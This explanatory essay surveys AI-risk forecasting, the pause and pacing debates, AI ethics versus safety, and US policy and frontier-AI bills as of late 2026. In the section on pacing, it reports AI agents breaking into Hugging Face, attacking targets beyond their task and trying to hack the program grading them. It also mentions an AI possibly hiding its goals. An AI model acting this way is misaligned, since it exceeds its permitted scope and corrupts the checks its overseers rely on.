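Geoffrey Hinton's most famous wrong prediction came in 2016, when he said that people should stop training radiologists because it was "completely obvious" that AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Programs did become very good at reading some scans, but American hospitals offered a record number of radiology training places in 2025. Hinton was thinking about what a program could detect in an image and not about how hospitals adopt one. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make this distinction between capability and adoption.

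Some bold forecasts can't be fully judged yet. Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI employee, argued in a 2024 essay that AGI by 2027 was strikingly plausible. *Situational Awareness* (2026), a scorecard named after the essay, rates three of the essay's main predictions as on track, four as undecided and one as clearly wrong. The wrong one was that freely available models would fade. Anthropic's forecast of "powerful AI" by early 2027 has only months left. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, a researcher who takes AI risk very seriously gave it about a 6% chance.

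### The tournament's scores

People who make bets or write scenarios choose their own questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament allows a fairer comparison because it gave superforecasters and experts the same questions. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions to be resolved. Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts.

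| What AI achieved | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

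The same improvements in language models raised all four results, so these are not four separate mistakes. The superforecasters' caution helped them on other questions. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Neither beat a simple rule that extended the existing trend, or even one that assumed nothing would change.

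The institute's later panel seems to have underestimated AI again. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) asked 277 experts in August and September 2025 how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous mathematics problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. The median expert said 60% by 2040, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). AIgazine's *LEAP Experts Forecast 18% of Work Hours AI-Assisted by 2030* gives their figure for 2030 as 20%. AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven, in November 2026.

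An event with a 20% chance happens one time in five, so this result alone doesn't prove anyone's forecast wrong. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) set a stricter test, which required an AI to work independently and a journal to publish the result. A proof that a mathematician guided for months would not qualify. The median forecast from its 17 forecasters was December 2035.

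AI has also caught up with human forecasters sooner than some of them expected. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* describes a disagreement between the statistician Nate Silver, who thought AI would need 10 to 15 years to match the best human forecasters, and the economist Tyler Cowen, who said one or two. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (August 2026), de Neufville withdrew his earlier doubts and reported the institute's finding that AI agents probably forecast as well as skilled humans.

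A later tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus had a similar result. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professional forecasters scored higher than the ten best AI forecasters, but by a margin that could easily be due to chance. Four of the professionals beat every individual AI. Cowen's prediction was much closer than Silver's.

One-year forecasts have been more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that most predictions of that year's test scores were close, although one was 20 points too low. People seem to predict AI progress better one year ahead than three or four years ahead.

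### Does a good record make someone right about extinction?

The tournament could test this directly, because the same people had answered both short-run and long-run questions. The Forecasting Research Institute found that every correlation between short-run accuracy and long-run risk estimates was close to zero, so neither doomers nor sceptics could claim the support of the better short-run forecasters. Only 38 questions had known outcomes, and most were not about AI, so the test could have missed a modest relationship. A larger group of questions will have answers in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and experts 9%.

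Good forecasts of capability also don't confirm forecasts of doom because the case for catastrophe depends on more than capability. Giving each of its first five steps a 50% chance makes catastrophe about 3% likely. If the events of 2026 make someone certain of the second step, that machines will match us soon, her estimate only doubles, to about 6%. If she also becomes certain that machines can match us and will go far beyond us, it reaches 25%. The remaining uncertainty is whether AI will pursue goals that nobody intended and whether people will fail to stop it, and a mathematics score is very little evidence of either. Fast progress might make people more likely to fail by leaving them less time to prepare, but that claim needs its own evidence.

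Sceptics take a similar shortcut when they point out that every predicted doomsday so far has been false. In *Enlightenment Now*, Pinker recalls the fear that the millennium bug would bring down civilisation. But this would be equally true the day before a real doomsday. Nobody would survive human extinction to record it, so people would see only false alarms however dangerous their situation was.

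Survival is still some evidence. The philosopher John Leslie imagined a prisoner who faces a firing squad of fifty marksmen, all of whom miss. The prisoner could not have observed his own death, but he would be right to suspect that they meant to miss. In the same way, someone who was almost sure that AI would kill everyone by 2025 has been refuted and should lose credibility, but someone who gave it a 2% chance has not been refuted. False alarms about comets or computer clocks are weak evidence about AI, because the reasons behind them were so different.

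Predictions of disasters that leave survivors are a fairer test, since people can check whether the disasters happened. So far, these predictions have often been too early. Neither the flood of propaganda that Kokotajlo predicted nor the mass-casualty incident predicted for 2025 happened on time. The AI agents that broke into other companies' computers in 2026 did real but limited damage.

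## What does each side want done first about AI safety?

People's priorities depend mostly on which steps of the argument that AI will cause a catastrophe they accept. Anyone who thinks superintelligence would almost certainly kill us will want governments to forbid it, while someone who thinks careful developers could control it will want more time and research. People who doubt that it is coming soon would rather tackle the harm AI already does, strengthen society's defences or get the benefits sooner. These aims conflict less than the arguments suggest, and some of the angriest disputes of autumn 2026 were between people who agree about the danger.

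### Stop or slow down?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want a worldwide halt to advanced AI development. In a hostile review, *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) summarises their view as near-certainty that superintelligence will destroy humanity or make it obsolete. In their book, Yudkowsky and Soares propose a treaty that would put the most advanced AI chips under international monitoring. They suggest making it illegal to keep more than eight of the best chips of 2024 outside that monitoring. They would also ban the publication of research into more efficient methods, and would have countries bomb a rogue data centre if warnings failed.

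This is drastic, but it follows from what they believe. If any superintelligence would kill everyone, it makes no difference who builds it, and even a war might be the lesser danger. Someone who puts the risk at 5% will worry much more about the war. The chip limit would also have to keep falling, because better methods let developers do more with fewer chips.

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed a much milder statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that AI might soon automate AI research, and asked the US government to support international work on "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" that process. The signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. They wanted companies and countries to have a way to slow down together if the need arose, because each is under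 pressure not to slow down alone, but they were not asking anyone to slow down yet.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) went further in September and argued that the slowdown should begin. He gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was the break-in at Hugging Face, where OpenAI's agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the program that was grading them. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet. Gibson (2026) reported in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* that the heads of other large AI companies had also called for a slowdown.

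Amodei's plan has three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits to the speed of progress, with help from governments where the law makes such agreements difficult. Finally, the United States and other democracies would seek an agreement with authoritarian governments. He says the plan does not mean halting technical progress.

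He thinks the pause campaigners wanted in 2023 made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. Studying them would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Today's models do misbehave in ways researchers can learn from, so he believes an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk.

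In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei calls a complete stop "both infeasible and undesirable". He proposes laws that would require risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators, limit how fast AI can improve AI, and control the pace of frontier development as a whole. According to Parekh (2026), in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, Anthropic will now wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, and has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. The law Amodei wants would extend the 14-day wait to 60 to 90 days.

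METR found that AI time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months (110 days), so a 14-day wait covers about an eighth of a doubling, while a 90-day wait covers about four-fifths. Anthropic's voluntary limit therefore serves more to demonstrate the idea than to slow development, which is probably all that one company under competitive pressure would accept.

Amodei and Yudkowsky disagree most about what researchers could do with the time gained by slowing down. Amodei thinks that good engineering can make the risk very small, and he rejects the picture of AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice". Yudkowsky thinks nobody is close to knowing how to make the risk that small, so a year or two would change little. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts his optimism without really arguing for it. The complaint is fair because the whole case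 for slowing down instead of stopping depends on that optimism.

### Who would check the companies?

Some people in AI safety put evaluation first, because any slowdown needs outsiders who can tell whether companies are keeping their promises. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team for METR in the late summer of 2026. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), he argues that competition pushes every frontier company to spend too little on safety, and that Anthropic has avoided an incident as bad as OpenAI's partly through luck.

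Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Dave Karpf, who studies technology and politics, thinks the comparison fails. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) writes that banks admit supervisors because governments force them to, under threat of heavy fines. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000, so an evaluator with the same skills who earns a fifth of that will eventually apply for one. If AI companies or their investors pay the evaluators properly, the evaluators depend on the people they are checking. Karpf compares this to Arthur Andersen, the accountancy firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed.

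Both men can cite METR's record at Anthropic. METR disagreed publicly with the company about the warning threshold, which a captured auditor would have avoided, but Anthropic was still able to cut key evidence from METR's report. Inspectors with legal powers would be in a stronger position, and Amodei wants governments to make embedded evaluators compulsory. According to *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* (Nichols, 2026), in October the scientists also wanted companies to make AI breaches public.

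### Resilience or speed

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan would put resilience at the centre of AI safety, limiting the damage AI can do instead of limiting AI. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), they expect highly capable models to remain widely available, whatever the leading companies do. They therefore see alignment as one defence among many, which can't be enough on its own because somebody will always have a model without safeguards.

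Defences of this kind include software companies using AI to find security holes before attackers do, and firms that make DNA to order checking whether a customer is ordering part of a dangerous virus. *AI as Normal Technology* also argues against keeping powerful models at a few companies, because a single failure at one of them could then do enormous damage. Woollaston (2026), in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?*, reports that the OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to "societal resilience".

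Kapoor and his colleagues criticise people who want to slow AI down for believing, as the AI companies do, that capability decides everything. They are equally critical of people who defend existing institutions for their own sake, for instance by resisting driverless cars that are safer than human drivers. They take the possibility of self-improving AI seriously, but note that when they had AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected them.

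Resilience makes sense if AI resembles a dangerous tool or a clever criminal. A doomer will object that society can't harden itself against something that finds new weaknesses faster than people repair the old ones. The programme also has an internal tension, because Kapoor and his colleagues expect institutions to change slowly, which must include those that are supposed to become resilient. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky warn in *Load-Bearing* (2026) that American infrastructure is already adopting AI faster than anyone can guard against the risks. A slowdown would give the people guarding it more time, and Kapoor and his colleagues accept that slowing change can be useful.

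Others want to go faster. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote in his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that slowing AI would lead to deaths, and that deaths AI could have prevented were "a form of murder". Amodei feels some of this urgency too. He believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and his father died of an illness that became curable a few years later. The case for speed is strong for someone who denies that AI could escape control, but for anyone else it depends on the size of the risk.

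### Does a low risk justify action?

Suppose a safety measure would remove a tenth of the risk of human extinction. With 8.2 billion people alive, it would save an average of 8.2 billion × the risk × 0.1 lives.

| Risk of extinction | Expected deaths | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 41 million | 4.1 million |
| 5% | 410 million | 41 million |
| 20% | 1.64 billion | 164 million |

Someone who puts the risk at 20% sees forty times as much benefit as someone who puts it at 0.5%. But even the lower figure, 4.1 million lives, is roughly seven years of deaths from malaria, and it ignores everyone who might be born later. A person can think the doomers are probably wrong and still want governments to spend a good deal on prevention. *Big bang, low bar* (2024) argues more generally that the worse a disaster would be, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. The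 article was a reply to a *Nature* editorial that told people to stop talking about an AI doomsday.

The calculation changes when a safety measure has a serious downside, such as delaying AI's benefits. About 62 million people die each year. If AI would one day prevent a tenth of those deaths, delaying it by a year would mean 6.2 million more deaths. That is more than the 4.1 million lives saved at a risk of 0.5%, but far fewer than the 164 million saved at 20%. The lives lost and saved are equal at a risk of about 0.76%. Andreessen and Yudkowsky could therefore agree on every number except the risk and still reach opposite conclusions about a one-year delay.

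They would also need to agree that the measure works. If it has one chance in ten of removing a tenth of the risk, the benefit at 0.5% falls to 410,000 lives. A treaty might even increase the danger if it drove research into secret laboratories. People also estimate rare events so badly that a figure like 0.5% may mean nothing. At one in a million, which is still higher than the typical answer when the Forecasting Research Institute asked the public for odds, the measure would save 820 lives if it did remove a tenth of the risk. The low bar is a sound principle, but it can't help someone who has no idea which of these probabilities to use.

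### Harms that already exist

Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist formerly at Google, focus on what AI is doing to people now. In 2018 Gebru and Joy Buolamwini tested commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph. The programs misclassified at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men but up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women. In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), Bender, Gebru and their co-authors warned that large language models absorb prejudice from their training text, use a great deal of energy and produce fluent sentences that readers mistake for a sign of understanding. Google pushed Gebru out in a dispute over the paper, though the company said she had resigned.

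When campaigners called for a six-month pause in 2023, Bender and Gebru objected that the campaigners were worrying about imaginary minds while companies exploited workers and took other people's data. They wanted laws that would make companies disclose what they train on and hold them accountable for the results. In *AI Risks*, Schneier and Sanders (2023) call this camp "reformers" and include among its concerns racist policing and the poorly paid contractors in Kenya who did traumatic work for OpenAI. These harms already exist, so the reformers' priorities don't depend on any p(doom) or on AI improving further.

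Many reformers also think the danger of extinction is a fantasy. Meredith Whittaker, a former Google employee who now runs the messaging service Signal, called it "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story". The two fields have become known as AI ethics and AI safety. Scott Aaronson assumed the names meant the same thing until he took a year's leave to work on safety at OpenAI and discovered that the two communities "despise each other".

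In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2024) concludes that the demands for silence come overwhelmingly from the ethics side, although he had expected equal hostility from both. Safety researchers rarely object to work on bias, although Geoffrey Hinton has said that machines replacing us would be a more serious threat. Häggström admits that his own sympathies are with AI safety. A simple explanation for the asymmetry is also that people who think a danger is imaginary have more reason to want others to stop discussing it than people who think a real problem is less urgent.

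The reformers' complaint depends on the assumption that attention is limited, so that every article about extinction replaces one about bias. Häggström points out that alarm about one danger might instead make people take AI as a whole more seriously. Funding and attention for AI ethics rose in 2023 after the warnings about extinction, but the release of ChatGPT shortly before could explain the rise just as well.

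### Does talk of extinction distract people?

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments from 2024 that tested the claim. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about present harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing wouldn't affect the answers.

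Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of harm. In the second and third studies they also rated how likely the harms were and how serious they would be.

| What people rated after reading about extinction | Study | Scale | Change from control group | Statistically significant after correction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | Yes |
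| The same | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | Yes |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | Yes |
| The same | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | No |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | No |
| The same | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | No |
| Seriousness of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | No, but very close (p = 0.051) |
| The same | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | No |

The correction is needed because when researchers test many things, a few results will look impressive by chance. Only one row suggests distraction, and that effect disappeared when Hoes and Gilardi retested it with a larger sample. In the first study, reading about extinction also made people rate AI as more capable of causing immediate harm. In every group of the third study, people thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harm than existential harm. Hoes had no obvious wish to help the doomers, since *Worries About AI Are Usually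 Complements Not Substitutes* quotes her referring to "sci-fi doom" when she announced the result.

This is good evidence that warnings about extinction don't make ordinary readers care less about bias or lost jobs. It is weaker evidence about legislators and funders, who worry the reformers most, and nobody has run an equally good test on them. Participants in an experiment can rate every danger highly, but legislators and funders have limited time and money, so they have to choose between dangers. The experiments also measured the effect of a few minutes' reading on volunteers from an online panel, and years of headlines might have a different effect.

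In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that those about jobs, relationships or mental health raised concern more than those about extinction. Doomers who care only about extinction might therefore win more support for regulation by talking about unemployment.

### Measures that several camps support

A person can support the same law as an opponent without accepting the opponent's view of AI.

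| Measure | Why a doomer might want it | Why a reformer might | Why a supporter of resilience might |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public reports of AI incidents | Early warning that control is slipping | Evidence for holding companies responsible | Defenders learn what to repair |
| Independent inspection of models | It may reveal unintended goals | It may reveal bias and misused data | It shows how systems fail in practice |
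| Protection for whistleblowers | Staff can expose a reckless training run | Staff can expose exploitation | Regulators learn of problems sooner |
| Better computer security | A rogue AI finds fewer easy targets | Criminals steal less personal data | Attacks do less damage, whoever launches them |

The camps could easily support the same inspectorate and then fight over its instructions, because an inspector who spends a month looking for hidden goals can't spend it testing for racial bias. Hardly anyone outside the doomers' camp wants a worldwide halt, and people who want faster development will resist most rules that delay a release. Still, the measures in the table are worth having across a wide range of risk estimates, so they are the obvious place to start.

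### Are the warnings a corporate plot?

Some critics say that AI companies talk about extinction to make their products sound powerful, to draw attention away from present harms, or to get rules that only large companies can afford to follow. Scott Alexander considers all three explanations "clearly false". He points out that people with no company to promote are just as worried, including the academics whom AI Impacts surveyed. Yann LeCun, who runs a $3 billion AI company, says he isn't worried. Several insiders have also made large personal sacrifices to speak out. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign an agreement not to criticise OpenAI when he left in 2024, although refusing could have cost him $2 million.

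Alexander's best evidence concerns Amodei, who can't have invented his fears about AI to sell a product because he voiced them before he had one. In October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and when he had no job in the technology industry, Amodei took part in a long debate with Yudkowsky about the dangers of superintelligence. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he was already warning about an arms race between developers and hoping they could learn to cooperate.

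Karpf accepts that Amodei is sincere but argues that his proposals would all benefit Anthropic. The company is ahead in the race that Amodei wants to slow, and it already carries out the tests he wants governments to impose on everyone. Karpf adds that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". Karpf wants governments to use existing law more aggressively against AI companies and to write new rules without letting the industry shape them.

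Alexander's evidence doesn't answer this. A person can honestly believe in a danger and also, without noticing, prefer the remedies that suit his business. Schneier and Sanders described a similar pattern in 2023, when heads of large AI companies called for regulation in general while their lobbyists asked the European Union to exempt general-purpose AI from its strictest rules. Parekh reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading after Amodei announced his speed limit. This suggests that investors didn't expect the limit to hurt the company, but one morning's trading could reflect many things, so it is weak evidence either way.

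The claim that companies made up the danger is therefore wrong, but it is reasonable to suspect that they will try to write rules that suit them. That suspicion should affect who designs the safeguards, though it has no bearing on whether AI is dangerous, because companies can profit from a real danger.

### Should worried people leave AI companies?

After Jacob Coxon's resignation in September 2026, people who feared extinction from AI began arguing about whether anyone who shared that fear should work at the companies building it. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio (2026) asked "the researchers I trained" to leave. He acknowledged that insiders have more information and resources, but said that their safety work was not slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicted with releasing the next model. He also admitted that he had once played down the danger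 so he could keep doing work he loved. Bengio runs LawZero, a non-profit trying to build AI that is safe by design, and he was partly recruiting for it.

Alexander attacked this position under the name SURA, short for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness". It holds that worried companies, employees and countries should all stop even if their rivals carry on. *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) sets out Alexander's reasoning. His first choice, Plan A, is a worldwide pause, but he doubts it will happen. Without one, he argues, survival depends on Plan C, in which the companies most concerned about alignment stay ahead and use their lead to make AI safe. If those companies have stopped, or their most careful employees have left, the least careful competitors will reach powerful AI first.

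Mowshowitz agrees that much of the hope lies in Plan C and calls this Alexander's strongest point. But he thinks anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason to continue. He also thinks that public resignations obviously work and that raising awareness can help both plans. The evidence on resignations is mixed. Coxon's warning reached an enormous audience but seems to have changed few people's minds about AI. Amodei called for a slowdown only days later, though he gave other reasons for it.

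Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objects to Plan C in *Contra Scott on SURA* (Vitalik, 2026). He argues that it amounts to the same thing as crude nationalism about AI, because both justify racing ahead on the grounds that "we are the good guys", which every competitor can tell itself. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes Alexander's reply that his first choice is a global pause, his second is a pause agreed among the most safety-minded companies, and racing is the fallback if both fail.

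In *Three Points About AI Safety*, Decker (2026) sides with Alexander. He argues that a company needs a lead to be able to take expensive precautions, so a pause by the leaders would only let more reckless companies catch up. He also sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within three years. Mechanize, an AI company, sponsored his post, though he says it did not influence his views.

Geoffrey Irving, an alignment researcher, thinks Alexander argued against too weak a version of the unilateral pause. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) proposes that a leading company stop its frontier training, move the staff to alignment and product work, and resume training if no other company pauses. A company six months ahead that paused for two months would still lead by about four months if its rivals kept training, and it would have done some extra safety research. But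 leads may be much shorter than that. The AI Futures Project estimated that the leading company was at most two months ahead in 2025, so a two-month pause would use up its whole lead.

The case for leaving also depends on the person's job. An engineer who makes models more capable speeds up the race, and her resignation slows it at least slightly. An alignment researcher who leaves may be replaced by someone who cares less about safety, though she may do more good outside, as Benton hopes to do at METR. The weakest part of the position Alexander attacks is that it makes no exception for alignment researchers.

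## Has the argument changed politics and law?

The argument has changed politics a great deal and law much less. By December 2026, warnings about AI catastrophe had helped produce three serious bills in Congress and a voluntary accord between the White House and six companies. Some American states had passed safety laws, but the federal government had not. President Trump signed the accord two weeks after calling the danger a hoax in mid-September.

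### From open letters to "opportunity"

Companies and governments responded quickly to the open letters of 2023. That July, seven companies promised President Biden that outside experts would test their models before release. In October, Biden ordered developers to report any training run of more than 10^26 calculations. In November, 28 countries, including the United States and China, met at Bletchley Park in England and signed a declaration warning of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from AI.

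Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. Weeks later Vice President J.D. Vance spoke at a summit in Paris. Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office, describes that speech in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) as an effort to move the conversation "from safety to opportunity". In June 2025 the government's AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The AI Action Plan followed in July, and Wilson Center's *America’s AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) quotes its statement that America was in "a race to achieve global dominance".

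David Sacks, Trump's AI czar, gave the argument behind this change that August, when he said the doomers were wrong. He mainly rejected the third step of their case, because no leading model had improved itself so much that its rivals could not catch up.

Republicans in Congress also tried to stop the states from regulating AI. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to drop a proposed ten-year ban on state AI rules, but Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, reported that Republicans tried again in November. California and New York passed laws on the most advanced models anyway.

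The administration's actions in 2026 were less relaxed than its speeches. In February the White House celebrated "the rejection of global governance" in *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). But on 2 June Trump ordered a voluntary system for federal review of frontier models. Its details were confidential, and in September ARI (2026), a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, published a coalition letter asking him to release them. The government had also temporarily banned one of Anthropic's more advanced models, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026).

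### A hoax, then an accord

Trump first responded to the September warnings by blaming "negative forces" (Duster, 2026, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*). The next day he called the idea of AI "taking over the World" a "HOAX", and wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He was denying the fifth step of the six-step argument, which is that people may fail to stop a dangerous AI.

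He also gave two reasons. He said that limits on AI would please only China, and he asked when an industry's leaders had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. He meant the question as a reason to distrust them, but they might also be calling for regulation because they are frightened.

On 29 September Trump and the heads of the AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is now the administration's term for all AI). The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which owns xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

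- Controls that monitor what models can do, and whether they are aligned, during training and use.
- An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
- An outside auditor who checks them independently.
- A committee of independent board members who receive everyone's reports and make sure that the company fixes the problems.

The Accord imposes no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. Amodei called it only "a start", whereas Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were "accepting responsibility" (Basu, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026). Trump also planned a ten-person oversight board and promised to support the rapid construction of data centres (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026).

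The Accord had no dates at first. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported that a White House task force adopted its charter in mid-October. The task force agreed deadlines with the companies on 3 December. By 31 December each company must form its safety team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it must have minimum internal standards for those controls. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying that the companies "will aim to" have a board committee review compliance by the same date, which is a softer commitment than the others.

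Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the auditors have no deadline. Hiring an auditor is also the easy part, since Anthropic had already let METR's staff work inside the company. Even an honest audit would be worth little if the internal standard were lenient. Still, a president who had dismissed fears of rogue AI signed a document about alignment and models that break into other people's systems. The Accord addresses unintended goals, the fourth step in the doomers' argument, fairly seriously but leaves the remedy to the companies.

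### Three bills and three views of the danger

*Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists three Senate proposals in September: Kennedy's bill, a call from Senator Bernie Sanders to ban superintelligence and a safety bill from Senator Josh Hawley. Senators expected none of them to advance. Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing for a vote, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). In the House, none of the eleven bills covered in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) had reached the floor.

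Three proposals stood out by December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). None had become law as of 4 December.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) |
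| Trigger for intervention | Imminent catastrophic risk (July version) | A developer wants to release an advanced model | A model fails government standards, or poses a serious and immediate danger |
| Who tests or assesses | Independent verifiers | Independent verifiers | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| What the government could stop | Development, release or internal use, for limited periods (July version) | Release without approval | Release, and growth in capabilities beyond a set rate |
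| Implied view of risk | Emergencies are rare and recognisable | A powerful model needs clearance first | AI could become dangerous while companies are still building it |

The Office of Representative Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) is the most detailed account of the FRONTIER Act, but it covers the July version, which she has since revised. That version defined a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model contributes to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, in one incident. The incident could involve help with a weapon, an attack that the model carried out without meaningful human oversight, or a model that escaped its developer's control. People who fear only that terrorists will use chatbots and people who fear that AI will turn against humans could therefore both support this definition.

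Under that version, independent verifiers would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. A verifier who found an imminent danger would have 72 hours to refer it to the Commerce Secretary. The Secretary could suspend work on the model for 45 days on a preliminary finding, or for 90 days on a full one. If the company challenged the order, the Secretary would have to justify it.

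This design is reasonable for a danger that people can see coming. A doomer would worry about the word "imminent", because an AI that was hiding its goals might look safe until it was too late to act. The cost-benefit test would also legally require a verifier to weigh benefits against a risk that nobody knows how to measure, which is the same problem that p(doom) has.

The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, much as drug companies must before selling a new drug. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. Approval before release would still come late for anyone who thinks an AI could become dangerous inside a laboratory.

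The SAFE AI Act addresses that fear. Government evaluators would test models before companies used them internally, and developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models took against other people. CAISI could also set "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and require human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues take to mean that it could forbid fully automated AI research. The Act is the only one of the three that treats an intelligence explosion as something to regulate. A sceptic who expects slow change could support the liability rules but see no need to limit how fast capabilities grow.

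Its weak point is that most of its measures would take 18 months to start, although the Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers almost at once. If METR's doubling time of 3.6 months held, AI time horizons would become 32 times as long in those 18 months.

Federal AI proposals became less restrictive of state laws between June and December. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covers the June forerunner of the FRONTIER Act, which would have overridden state laws for three years. The July bill, sponsored by the Republican Jay Obernolte with Trahan's support, would have blocked new state rules on the same subjects. All three December proposals leave stronger state laws in force. Obernolte has not formally joined Trahan's revised bill, so the change may have lost it Republican support.

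Anthropic circulated its own draft bill, which Politico published in October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judges it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argues that it might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. Anthropic then promised to revise the bill, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). This episode supports the suspicion that a sincerely worried company will still prefer rules that suit it, and is better evidence for it than any share price.

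### Did AI matter in the midterms?

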